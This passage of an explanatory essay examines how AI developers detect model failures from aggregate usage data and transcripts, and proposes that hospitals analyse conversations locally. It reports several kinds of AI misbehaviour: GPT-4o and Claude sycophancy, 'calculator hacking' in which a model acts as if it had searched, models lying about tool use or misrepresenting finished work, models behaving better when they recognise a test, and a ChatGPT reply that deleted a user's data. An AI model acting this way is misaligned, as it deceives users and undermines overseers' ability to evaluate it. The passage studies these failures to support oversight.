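Some hospital staff are allowed to read the conversations, which gives the hospital an option the pilot lacked. A radiologist could review the 47 flagged conclusions in an afternoon and report that 18 contained real errors. This would remove all the false alarms, though it would not find the two errors the model missed. The hospital could also check 50 conversations before the full run and tell the developer which questions the model had misinterpreted, without sending any of the text.

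If the developer does have to reword a question, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same month's conversations. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a jump in the next report came from the model or from the wording.

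## Which problems aggregate analysis found and which needed transcripts

The outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot could not open conversations to find the reason for a total they didn't understand. Anthropic's safety staff can read conversations, and they relied on that access when they used Clio to catch abuse in 2024.

### Abuse that Anthropic found with Clio

A spam network that Anthropic removed first appeared as a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, all on one topic but from many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report two similar discoveries. In one, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In the other, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it caught some activity that a search for matching text would have missed.

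Anthropic had to know who was responsible before it could act on these leads. Its safety runs therefore omit the minimum group sizes and the final privacy audit, and they let staff link results to accounts. A few authorised staff then reviewed the suspicious clusters and could read flagged conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically because of a cluster.

These cases are good evidence that clustering can expose abuse, but they don't show that it can do so with the privacy protections on. With them on, an analyst might still have seen the keyword cluster, since it was large and came from many accounts, but could not have distinguished a spam network from a class of marketing students doing the same exercise.

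Anthropic also used Clio to look for harms that nobody had predicted, for example before the 2024 US elections. Claude picked out conversations about American politics and voting, Clio clustered them, and safety staff reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led Anthropic to run Clio again, read some conversations and remove accounts. Most of the activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited, so the search mostly found a harm that Anthropic already knew about. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

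### Mistakes by the safety classifiers

Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the researchers looked at the clusters where they differed.

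The classifiers often flagged people asking for help with job applications, perhaps because a CV contains so much personal information that the request resembles an attempt to track someone. They also flagged players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons who were discussing how much damage a creature could do. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

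The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so they found only where two AI systems disagreed. The titles alone show that the Dungeons & Dragons flags were mistakes. The 31% is harder to interpret because some of the role-play may have been acceptable, and someone would have to read a sample to find out.

Of Clio's safety uses, finding a classifier's false positives would transfer most easily to a customer's private conversations. Job applications are common enough to meet any reasonable minimum group size, and nobody needs to know who wrote them. An engineer who learns that the classifier wrongly flags them can write a fake CV and reproduce the fault within minutes. A hospital could report that a safety filter often blocks questions about drug overdoses, and the developer could write its own test questions.

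### The update that users liked too much

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

Automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing totals such as thumbs-up ratings and amount of use. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had used the model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update, finishing the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version.

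The totals may well have been accurate, since people often enjoy flattery. But they measured whether users liked the answers, and OpenAI also needed to know whether the answers were honest. Training had the same weakness. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The behaviour that the ratings encouraged was therefore also likely to do well in the A/B test.

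OpenAI could have counted sycophantic answers directly. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company has since added such tests and promised to block releases over qualitative concerns even when the totals look good. The case shows that a developer can rely on the wrong total, but it is weaker evidence that developers need users' transcripts, because the testers sensed the problem by talking to the model themselves.

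### Sycophancy rates that guided training

A year later, Anthropic did count sycophantic answers, in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Researchers took a million Claude.ai conversations, kept about 639,000 from different users, and used a model to pick out the roughly 38,000 in which someone wanted advice about their own life. Another automated check judged whether Claude had pushed back where it should have, held its position under pressure and given only deserved praise.

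Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. It might agree that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or help a user see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness. The rate was higher in conversations about spirituality, at 38%, but Anthropic worked on relationships first because they came up so often that they accounted for about a third of all sycophantic conversations.

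The totals also suggested that pushback from users was a cause. Users challenged Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when challenged (18% against 9%). Anthropic identified how users pushed back, such as by giving a lot of one-sided detail, and trained Claude Opus 4.7 on synthetic conversations in which users did the same. That model was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor.

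This is strong evidence that developers can use totals to decide what to work on. But Anthropic measured the improvement with real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. It gave the new model the first part of a conversation in which an older Claude had been sycophantic, presented the older model's replies as the new model's own, and checked whether the new model stopped being sycophantic. Staff had also read some shared conversations to check the automated grading. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between models.

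An earlier Clio study shows how much the choice of question matters. Anthropic found that users typically became more positive during conversations about emotional support and personal advice, and took this as a sign that Claude did not reinforce negative patterns. But users may also feel better after Claude assures them that an argument was all their partner's fault, so asking only about mood could miss bad advice.

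### Counting goblins

OpenAI came closest to fixing a fault using totals alone when its models began to mention goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI then checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

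This did not look alarming, and the company found the cause only after goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4. A breakdown by personality setting then showed that "Nerdy", which users could choose in ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as all other responses.

OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward had favoured answers with goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers in other styles, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training examples. The company retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress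 the habit.

Customers could send a developer this kind of count without revealing conversations, as long as the word was common enough to stand out from the noise. The developer would then look for the cause in its own training data, as OpenAI did. But people had to notice the word "goblin" before anyone could count it, and most faults are harder to count than a word. For example, a program can't detect that a radiology conclusion omits a tumour by searching for a particular word.

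### Faults that blurred together

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). Another put odd characters or broken code into some answers. The third made Claude choose worse wording more often.

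Each fault affected different models and machines at different rates, so users' complaints did not point to any one cause. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic's internal checks missed the problems at first, and the company could identify them only after many users had complained. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, shows that the company had found the causes by 12 September.

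A simple average can easily hide such a fault. If a bug spoils one answer in ten on machines that handle a fifth of the traffic, the overall failure rate rises by only two percentage points, which could look like normal variation. A breakdown by machine would make the fault obvious, but someone would have to think of making one.

As part of its remedies, Anthropic promised better tools for investigating users' reports "without sacrificing user privacy", which suggests that its privacy rules had limited what engineers could examine. The faulty machines were Anthropic's own, whereas if a similar bug affected a model on a hospital's server, the developer could not inspect the conversations or the hardware.

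Much the same thing happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning so that users would not have to wait so long.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour.
- On 16 April, it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions, which made its code worse.

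Together, these problems looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's tests and its staff's own use did not reproduce them at first, partly because two unrelated changes hid the memory bug from engineers. Anthropic says users ultimately made the fixes possible by sending feedback through the product or posting specific, reproducible examples online. An aggregate score did help with the word limit, however. When engineers removed lines from Claude's instructions and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed that the limit had lowered performance by 3%.

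One user, Stella Laurenzo, had meanwhile done an aggregate analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are the agent's requests to read a file, run a command and so on. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching before it acted towards editing straight away (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026), and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic did not confirm all of this, but the symptoms closely matched the faults it found.

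Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that one update had hidden Claude's reasoning from the screen but had not reduced it. A customer who measures visible reasoning could mistake such an update for a decline in quality. Customers can detect a change in their own records, but they may need the developer to tell them what else changed at the same time.

### What an AI reader can find in a whole conversation

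Some failures become visible only when a person or program reads the whole conversation. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI used AI models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then to judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

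In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel program to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. Someone reading a summary of the request would learn only that the user wanted help with Excel. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it. No single reply would have looked like a serious fault.

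A model read the transcripts first here, so a customer could run the same kind of search privately and share only descriptions of recurring faults. The customer would need a capable model, because Sheahan found that OpenAI's o1, a leading model a year earlier, was not good enough. False alarms could also be a problem, because Sheahan tested the judges on a collection with more misbehaviour than real traffic. In ordinary use, a larger share of their warnings would be wrong.

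### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI also uses transcripts to test models before release, with a method its researchers first described in December 2025. They take a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply in place of the old model's. A grading model then checks the new replies for misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations, after software had removed identifying details. The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts.

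The replays predicted a new model's behavior better than OpenAI's usual tests did. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" did so in seven. OpenAI had built those prompts around cases that its models handled badly, so they don't represent ordinary use.

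The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model, though they did better on the categories that changed most. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product.

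Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. This result is encouraging, but it was retrospective and concerns a single, fairly common fault. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

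Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises one. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional test conversations. The synthetic conversations that a hospital might share in place of real ones would need a similar check.

### How far public conversations can replace private ones

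Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 public WildChat conversations. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. If a fault occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an average error would give an estimate of about 4 or 24 with the public data, and about 6 or 18 with the private data. Private transcripts made the estimates more accurate, but by less than one might expect given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as it had in real use.

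Public data was much less useful for agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected to such work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. WildChat consists mostly of short chats. It would probably also be a poor substitute for German radiology reports, though neither study tested anything so specialised.

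For agents, even a complete transcript may not be enough, because the new model may take an action that the old one never tried, and the transcript won't show how the tools would have responded. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own employees, with another model imitating the tools' responses, and asked a judge to tell the replayed sessions from the real ones. The judge mistook the replay for the real session only 11.6% of the time at first. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A bank that wanted to help a developer reproduce an agent's mistake might have to supply a copy of its systems as well as the conversation.

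A customer that can't share any of this could run the replay itself. The developer would supply the new model and the grading questions, and the customer would return only the rates.

### The cases compared

The table shows where each kind of signal came from. A dash means that it played no clear part in the published account.

| Case | How common | Change over time | New kind of failure | Reproducible example | Who is responsible |
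|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated abuse of Claude, 2024 | – | – | Clusters | – | Clusters linked to accounts, then staff review |
| Safety classifier mistakes, 2024 | Flag rates by cluster | – | Clusters | – | – |
| GPT-4o sycophancy, 2025 | – | User ratings, which misled OpenAI | Testers and users | – | – |
| Claude server faults, 2025 | Request counts | – | Users' reports | – | – |
| Goblins, 2025–2026 | Word counts | Word counts | Users and staff | OpenAI's training outputs | – |
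| Claude Code faults, 2026 | – | A user's audit of session files | Users' reports | Examples from users | – |
| Claude's sycophantic advice, 2026 | AI-graded totals | Replays of shared conversations | – | Shared conversations | – |
| Calculator hacking, 2025–2026 | AI-graded conversations | Replays, with a 21-fold error | Replays, in hindsight | Replayed conversations | – |

The table can't show how often totals are enough, because the companies chose which cases to publish. Tamkin and colleagues picked their examples for the paper that introduced Clio. OpenAI and Anthropic explained the GPT-4o update and the Claude faults after users had complained, which makes users' reports look especially important. A developer that notices a fault on a dashboard and fixes it has little reason to write about it, so totals may reveal more problems than the table suggests. The table also omits failures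 that nobody noticed.

InfoQ notes that Anthropic's explanation of the Claude Code faults did not address another complaint, that the agent hands work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expect. This is visible only in detailed logs. One user also reported that the instructions to be brief were still there after Anthropic said it had removed them.

Almost all these products have many users who can complain in public, but hospital staff can't publish complaints that include patients' records. The developer of a hospital's model would therefore lose user complaints, the most important source of evidence in the Claude Code case, unless the hospital gave its staff a private way to report faults.

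## Running the analysis inside a customer's own network

Customers that can't send conversations to an AI developer could analyse them on their own computers and send only the results. Organisations outside the AI industry have worked this way for years, and the largest such system monitors the safety of medicines in the United States.

### How the FDA studies records it does not hold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs based on trials that are often too small to reveal rare side effects, so a 2007 law required it to monitor drugs actively once they are on sale. The FDA built a system called Sentinel to do this. The records it uses, mostly insurance claims, stay with insurers and health systems such as Aetna, Humana and Kaiser Permanente. In October 2025 these "data partners" were adding new records for 138.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Initiative (2025).

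Every partner keeps a copy of its data in the same format, so one program can run everywhere unchanged. The FDA sends a study design to the Sentinel Operations Center, led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, and the centre sends the partners a program. According to a presentation by the Sentinel Coordinating Center (2016), partners review the program before running it and the results before returning them. The centre then combines the results for the FDA.

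Under the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, partners return totals unless a question requires information about individuals, and even then they leave out names and other direct identifiers. The FDA can see each partner's figures separately but usually doesn't learn which partner they came from.

More than 120 Sentinel drug studies have contributed to FDA decisions or discussions since 2016, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes one that began with a published report of a single infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with the beta-blocker nadolol. The FDA used totals from Sentinel to find out how children were using beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell dangerously low. It then approved new warnings on the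 drugs' labels, based partly on those totals.

Sentinel can also look for side effects that nobody specified in advance. A program called TreeScan arranges diagnoses in a tree, from broad groups to specific conditions, and looks for branches with an unusually high number of cases among people who took a drug. By September 2025, two of these searches had produced alerts, and the FDA decided that neither needed a full evaluation. Most results matched what clinical trials had already found.

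Even a very large database can lack the details needed to answer a question. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA judged Sentinel's main system unable to assess 134 safety concerns. Apart from searches for unexpected harm in pregnancy, the most common reason, which applied to 60 concerns, was that the records lacked clinical details such as laboratory results. Too few patients was a reason for only three.

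When a claim isn't reliable enough, investigators go back to patients' charts, which the Sentinel Initiative calls the "gold standard" for checking its methods. *Sentinel Medical Chart Review Gap Analysis* (Kennedy, Lipowicz and colleagues, 2018) examined five such projects, which each requested 143 to 618 charts. Most charts arrived within ten weeks, but some took twelve. Contracts, retrieval, redaction and other work done before anyone extracted the medical facts accounted for 65% to 81% of the cost. People usually redacted the charts by hand. The partners and their contractors missed some identifying details, which the centre's staff had to remove after the charts had left the partners.

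### How hospitals test AI models with MedPerf

MedPerf sends AI models to hospitals, which run them on their own patients' data and return only scores (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023, *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*). The software arrives in containers, packages that run the same way on different computers. One prepares the hospital's data, another holds the model, and a third calculates the scores. The run needs no live connection, which makes it easier to establish exactly what leaves the hospital. According to MLCommons, the engineering consortium behind MedPerf, someone must approve the results before the hospital shares them.

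In its largest early test, MedPerf evaluated 41 tumour-outlining models at 32 sites on six continents. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) reports that such models did well on average across 32 institutions, but the worst results revealed failures specific to certain data. A developer who received only the average would not have known about those failures.

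Early users complained that MedPerf recorded too little about errors, which made faults hard to trace. Developers of any such tool will have this problem, because they can't inspect the hospital computer where their software crashed. Hospitals also store data in different ways, and *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) criticises MedPerf for having no complete method of translating between them. Each benchmark has to supply its own data preparation.

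MedPerf also needs correct answers to compare with the model's, such as a tumour outline that an expert draws on a scan before the test. A hospital's ordinary conversations with a chatbot have no correct answers prepared in advance.

### Crash reports that companies collect themselves

Microsoft's Windows Error Reporting collects information when software crashes. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann et al., 2009) describes a feature called Corporate Error Reporting, which lets a company's administrators send crash reports to a private server and forward all, some or none of them to Microsoft. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to collect about 2,000 reports from 200 computers.

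When a program crashes, the computer creates a label from details such as the program's name and version and where in the code it failed. In more than 90% of cases, Microsoft receives only this label, which it counts. If programmers need more, they can request an extract of the computer's memory the next time the same crash happens. By default, Microsoft tries to collect three extracts per label every 30 days. The extracts can contain personal information that software can't reliably find and remove, so Microsoft limits how much memory it collects and how staff may use it.

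Even a simple count can be valuable. In 2007 Microsoft noticed many crashes on computers with a particular processor. The manufacturer already knew about the fault but hadn't realised how often it occurred. It released a fix, and within two days crash reports had fallen to 20% of their peak.

Labels also make unexpected faults easy to count, because a crash that nobody foresaw automatically gets its own label. But Glerum and colleagues estimated that up to 37% of the reports from a test version of PowerPoint were under the wrong label. Rare faults emerged only because about a billion computers ran the reporting software. In a test version of Outlook, the least common quarter of reports was spread over 93% of the labels, so a single company would see few of those faults more than once.

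AI mistakes are harder to label. A model that omits a tumour keeps running normally, and the error can't be traced to a line of code, so a person or another model has to read the conversation and describe what went wrong.

### A design for an AI customer

An AI developer and a hospital could combine these methods. The developer would first send a package containing the analysis program, the questions, some invented conversations with known answers, and an open-weights model to read the real conversations. It would sign the package digitally so that the hospital could confirm who sent it and that nobody had altered it. Because a signature doesn't prove that software is harmless, the hospital's security staff would inspect the code and run it without network access.

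The developer might prefer to send its best model, or an unreleased one it wants to test, but the hospital could then copy the weights. Google DeepMind (2026) described a possible solution, in which a trusted execution environment hides a model's weights from its testers and the testers' questions from the model's owner. That system runs in Google's cloud, so the hospital would need similar hardware on site.

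Before the first run, the hospital, the developer and the works council would agree on the questions, each with "no problem" and "cannot tell" among its possible answers. Unlike a developer analysing stored chats, the hospital also has the reports that its radiologists signed. The program could compare each of the model's drafts with the signed version and count the cases in which the radiologist added a finding. This comparison would supply part of the missing answer key, but it would not catch findings that the radiologist also missed.

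The hospital would run the package once a month. A radiologist would check a sample of the model's answers against the conversations, and someone who knows the hospital's confidential business would read every line of the results before the hospital exported them. The exported file would be a short plain-text table with the same rows each month. It would also include the number of conversations analysed and the error rate the radiologist found.

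Even a table of numbers can hide a message. Forty counts of five digits each make 200 digits in total, which can encode about 80 letters, enough for a patient's name and diagnosis. To guard against a malicious package, the hospital could recount the answers with its own software and add the differential privacy noise itself.

If a total looked alarming, the developer would ask for an example. The hospital's staff could redact a real conversation, but Sentinel's experience suggests that redaction is slow and misses things. Writing an invented case with the same structure and running it several times on the hospital's copy of the model would usually be safer. If the model omitted the second lesion in seven of ten runs, the staff would send the invented findings, the model's version and settings, and a note of what it omitted. Microsoft's default of three extracts per label every 30 days suggests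 a reasonable limit on such requests.

Bonn may keep records for at most 30 days, so the hospital might have deleted a conversation by the time the developer read a monthly report and asked for an example. Staff would have to write examples of serious failures during the review, before the developer asked for them.

### Carrying the package across an air gap

An air-gapped hospital could follow the same procedure by hand. Staff would download the package on a connected computer, scan it for malware and copy it to a new disc. They would check the signature again on the isolated network before running anything. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but staff would have to copy it only once. Later packages could contain only new questions in a small text file.

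To return the results, staff could print the approved table on one sheet of paper and type the figures into a connected computer. This is slow, but a reviewer can read everything on the sheet, whereas a memory stick can carry hidden files. Every change to a question would need another round trip, so the developer should first test the question's wording carefully on invented reports. If an invented case failed to reproduce an important fault, the hospital could invite one of the developer's engineers to examine the original on site.

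### One month at a hospital with 2,000 users

A hospital with 2,000 users who average 25 conversations a month would have 50,000 conversations to analyze. If one graphics card takes two seconds to read a conversation and answer the questions, a month's conversations would take about 28 hours, or four nights of seven hours. A server drawing one kilowatt would use 28 kilowatt-hours, which costs about €8 at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour. The actual speed depends on the model and the length of the conversations. In jxnl's example, Kura processed 190 conversations in 21.9 seconds. At that rate, 50,000 would take about an hour and a half.

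A more capable model might take ten times as long, or nearly 12 days. The hospital could save time by analysing a random tenth of its conversations, but if a failure occurred four times that month, the sample would have a 66% chance of missing all four.

With an average of 100 conversations per cluster, the hospital would have 500 clusters. How many it could report depends on how unevenly the conversations are spread across them. In the table below, the largest cluster is twice the size of the second-largest, three times the size of the third, and so on, and each cluster has five conversations per user.

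| Minimum group size | Clusters that pass, out of 500 | Share of all conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 users | 147 | 82% |
| 50 users | 29 | 58% |
| 100 users | 14 | 48% |

If all the clusters were the same size instead, each would have 20 users, so all of them would pass a minimum of 10 and none would pass a minimum of 50. Either way, the developer would learn about common uses such as rewriting letters. Reading 147 descriptions at a minute each would take about two and a half hours, so staff time would cost far more than electricity.

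If the model omitted a second lesion in four conversations, each with a different radiologist, those conversations would probably be grouped into a larger cluster about imaging reports. If the failure wasn't on the agreed list and the hospital used a differentially private threshold with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the hospital would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of publishing it.

A listed question, such as "Did the draft omit a finding?", would work better inside the hospital. If the program caught all four omissions but also wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000, it would report about 54 omissions, nearly all false alarms. At five minutes each, a radiologist could check them in four and a half hours and reduce the count to the four real omissions. But the hospital would then have to withhold the count, because four is below the minimum of 10 users.

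The hospital and the developer should therefore agree in advance on what to do about rare but dangerous failures. The hospital's authorised staff may still look at groups below the minimum size, because the minimum only restricts what leaves the hospital. Once staff have found the four omissions, they could write an invented case and send it to the developer without a count. The hospital could also wait three months, by which time 12 different radiologists might have encountered the failure, or combine its count with those of other hospitals.

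### Small populations and fixed questions

Even with no privacy protection, one hospital's totals would be a poor way to detect change. If omitted findings rose from 40 one month to 60 the next, the increase of 20 would be twice the standard deviation expected from chance, about 10. The noise added to that difference for differential privacy at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of only 2. Across forty similar hospitals, the total would rise from 1,600 to 2,400, which chance could hardly explain.

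With a minimum of 10 users per reported activity, a clinic with 40 users could report only activities shared by at least a quarter of them. It would do better to report as part of a group of clinics, or to send invented examples without totals.

TreeScan suggests a way for fixed questions to catch some unforeseen failures. The developer could arrange possible mistakes in a tree, with a broad "omission" branch that divides into omitted lesions, fractures and implants. If these affected four, five and six users, the hospital would have to withhold all three counts, but it could report 15 users under "omission" if they were all different people. The developer would learn that the model was leaving things out and could write a more specific question for the next month.

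The tree would still need a branch for whatever went wrong. Medicine has had standard diagnosis codes for decades, yet inadequate codes were among the reasons Sentinel couldn't assess 43 of the concerns in the Sentinel Operations Center's report. No comparable list exists for mistakes in AI conversations. An "other" category would help if the hospital's staff read some of the conversations in it each month.

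### A customer who leaves out bad results

A hospital might hide bad totals because it fears lawsuits or embarrassment, or it might analyse the wrong folder by mistake. Honest errors like the second are easier to catch. Before Sentinel's partners make new data available for studies, they run software that checks more than 900 features of the data and lists anomalies to fix. An AI developer's package could similarly check for missing days, duplicate conversations and departments with no activity.

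The developer could use the invented conversations in the package to check whether the model worked properly. If 20 of 200 contained a known fault and the program found only two of them, the developer should distrust the other totals. Running the package in a trusted execution environment could also prove that the hospital had used the agreed program and had not edited its output. Neither method would reveal whether someone had deleted the worst conversations before the program ran.

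The software that runs the chatbot could make such deletions detectable by computing a short fingerprint of each conversation combined with the previous fingerprint. The hospital would send the developer the latest fingerprint every week. If it later removed a conversation that the fingerprint covered, the remaining records would no longer produce the same fingerprint. However, a hospital that controls its own server could run a second copy of the chatbot that kept no log.

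An independent auditor could compare the report with a random sample of conversations. If a hospital claimed to have no errors but 1% of its conversations contained one, a sample of 300 would include at least one error 95% of the time. If only four of 50,000 conversations contained a failure, a sample of the same size would have only about a 2% chance of including one. Audits would therefore discourage customers from hiding common problems but would do little to stop them from hiding rare ones.

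Customers would also have less reason to hide results if bad totals didn't count against them. A neutral coordinator could remove hospitals' names before passing on their figures, as Sentinel usually does. The coordinator would then have to question suspicious reports, since it would be harder for the developer to do so. Sentinel's partners probably have less to hide in any case, because Sentinel evaluates drug makers' products rather than the insurers' own work.

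### When the total itself is secret

In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of where its users ran and cycled. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that it showed the outlines of military bases in countries such as Syria and Afghanistan, where few local people used the app. The map kept individuals anonymous but revealed information about their workplaces.

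US rules on classified information address this problem. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows "classification by compilation", in which officials classify a collection of individually unclassified facts because together they reveal something that needs protection.

Suppose a military headquarters reports that requests to translate a certain language rose from 200 in May to 3,000 in June. The figure covers hundreds of users without identifying any of them, but it could reveal a planned operation. Adding enough noise to protect one user would not hide the increase, and adding enough to hide the whole organisation's activity would make the total useless. A series of monthly reports might also reveal something that no single report does, so a reviewer would have to compare each new report with all those already sent.

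Such a customer might leave out topics and volumes and send only the share of answers that staff had corrected, perhaps after a six-month delay. Even that share could be sensitive if an enemy could learn from it which tasks the model does badly.

The safest option is to send information only into the customer's network. Microsoft's system already matches new crashes with known fixes, and when Glerum and colleagues wrote their paper, 47% of reports of crashes in the core of Windows led to a software update. A developer could send a classified site a list of faults that other customers had found, with tests and workarounds, and the site's staff could check for them locally. The developer would learn nothing from the site in return.

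### Open-weights users with no contract

DeepSeek can't ask the hospital in Bonn to run a monthly analysis if it doesn't know that the hospital uses its model. It could publish an analysis package alongside the weights and invite users to send back totals. But hospitals with good IT departments would be more likely to respond, so the totals would not represent all users. Anyone could also send false reports, including a competitor that wanted the model to look bad.

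A hospital association could organise the work instead. It would know its members, agree on common questions with them and publish the combined results for any developer to read. MedPerf's test at 32 sites suggests that such coordination is feasible. MLCommons claims that researchers can evaluate several models in hours instead of months once a network of hospitals exists. DeepSeek would have no obligation to act on the findings, but because the weights are open, hospitals or other companies could try to correct the model themselves.

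### Would customers share their totals?

There is little direct evidence. Microsoft estimated that Windows XP users submitted 40% to 50% of their error reports, compared with 70% to 80% for Windows Vista, which let people consent once instead of every time. Convenience clearly matters, but these users were mostly deciding about crashes on their own computers, while a hospital also has to answer to patients, staff and regulators.

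Karargyris and colleagues identify a more basic obstacle, which is that a hospital that shares data may take on more of the risk than the AI developer and receive much less of the benefit. Returning only scores reduces the risk but doesn't increase the benefit. The FDA deals with this partly by paying for Sentinel's work. AI developers could offer hospitals lower prices, early fixes, or a comparison with similar hospitals that would show whether their error rates were unusual.

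Businesses' objections to Anthropic's 30-day rule and customers' help in designing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards don't show whether companies would agree to send usage totals. The businesses objected to outsiders storing their conversations, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards protects customers from misuse.

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published results from customers who analysed their own conversations for general learning. Microsoft's study of business Copilot users came closest in subject, but Microsoft already held those conversations. Phylliida ran a Clio-like analysis on local models, but it used public chats, and no developer was due to receive the results. MedPerf has tested models inside hospitals, but on data prepared for a benchmark rather than staff conversations with a chatbot.
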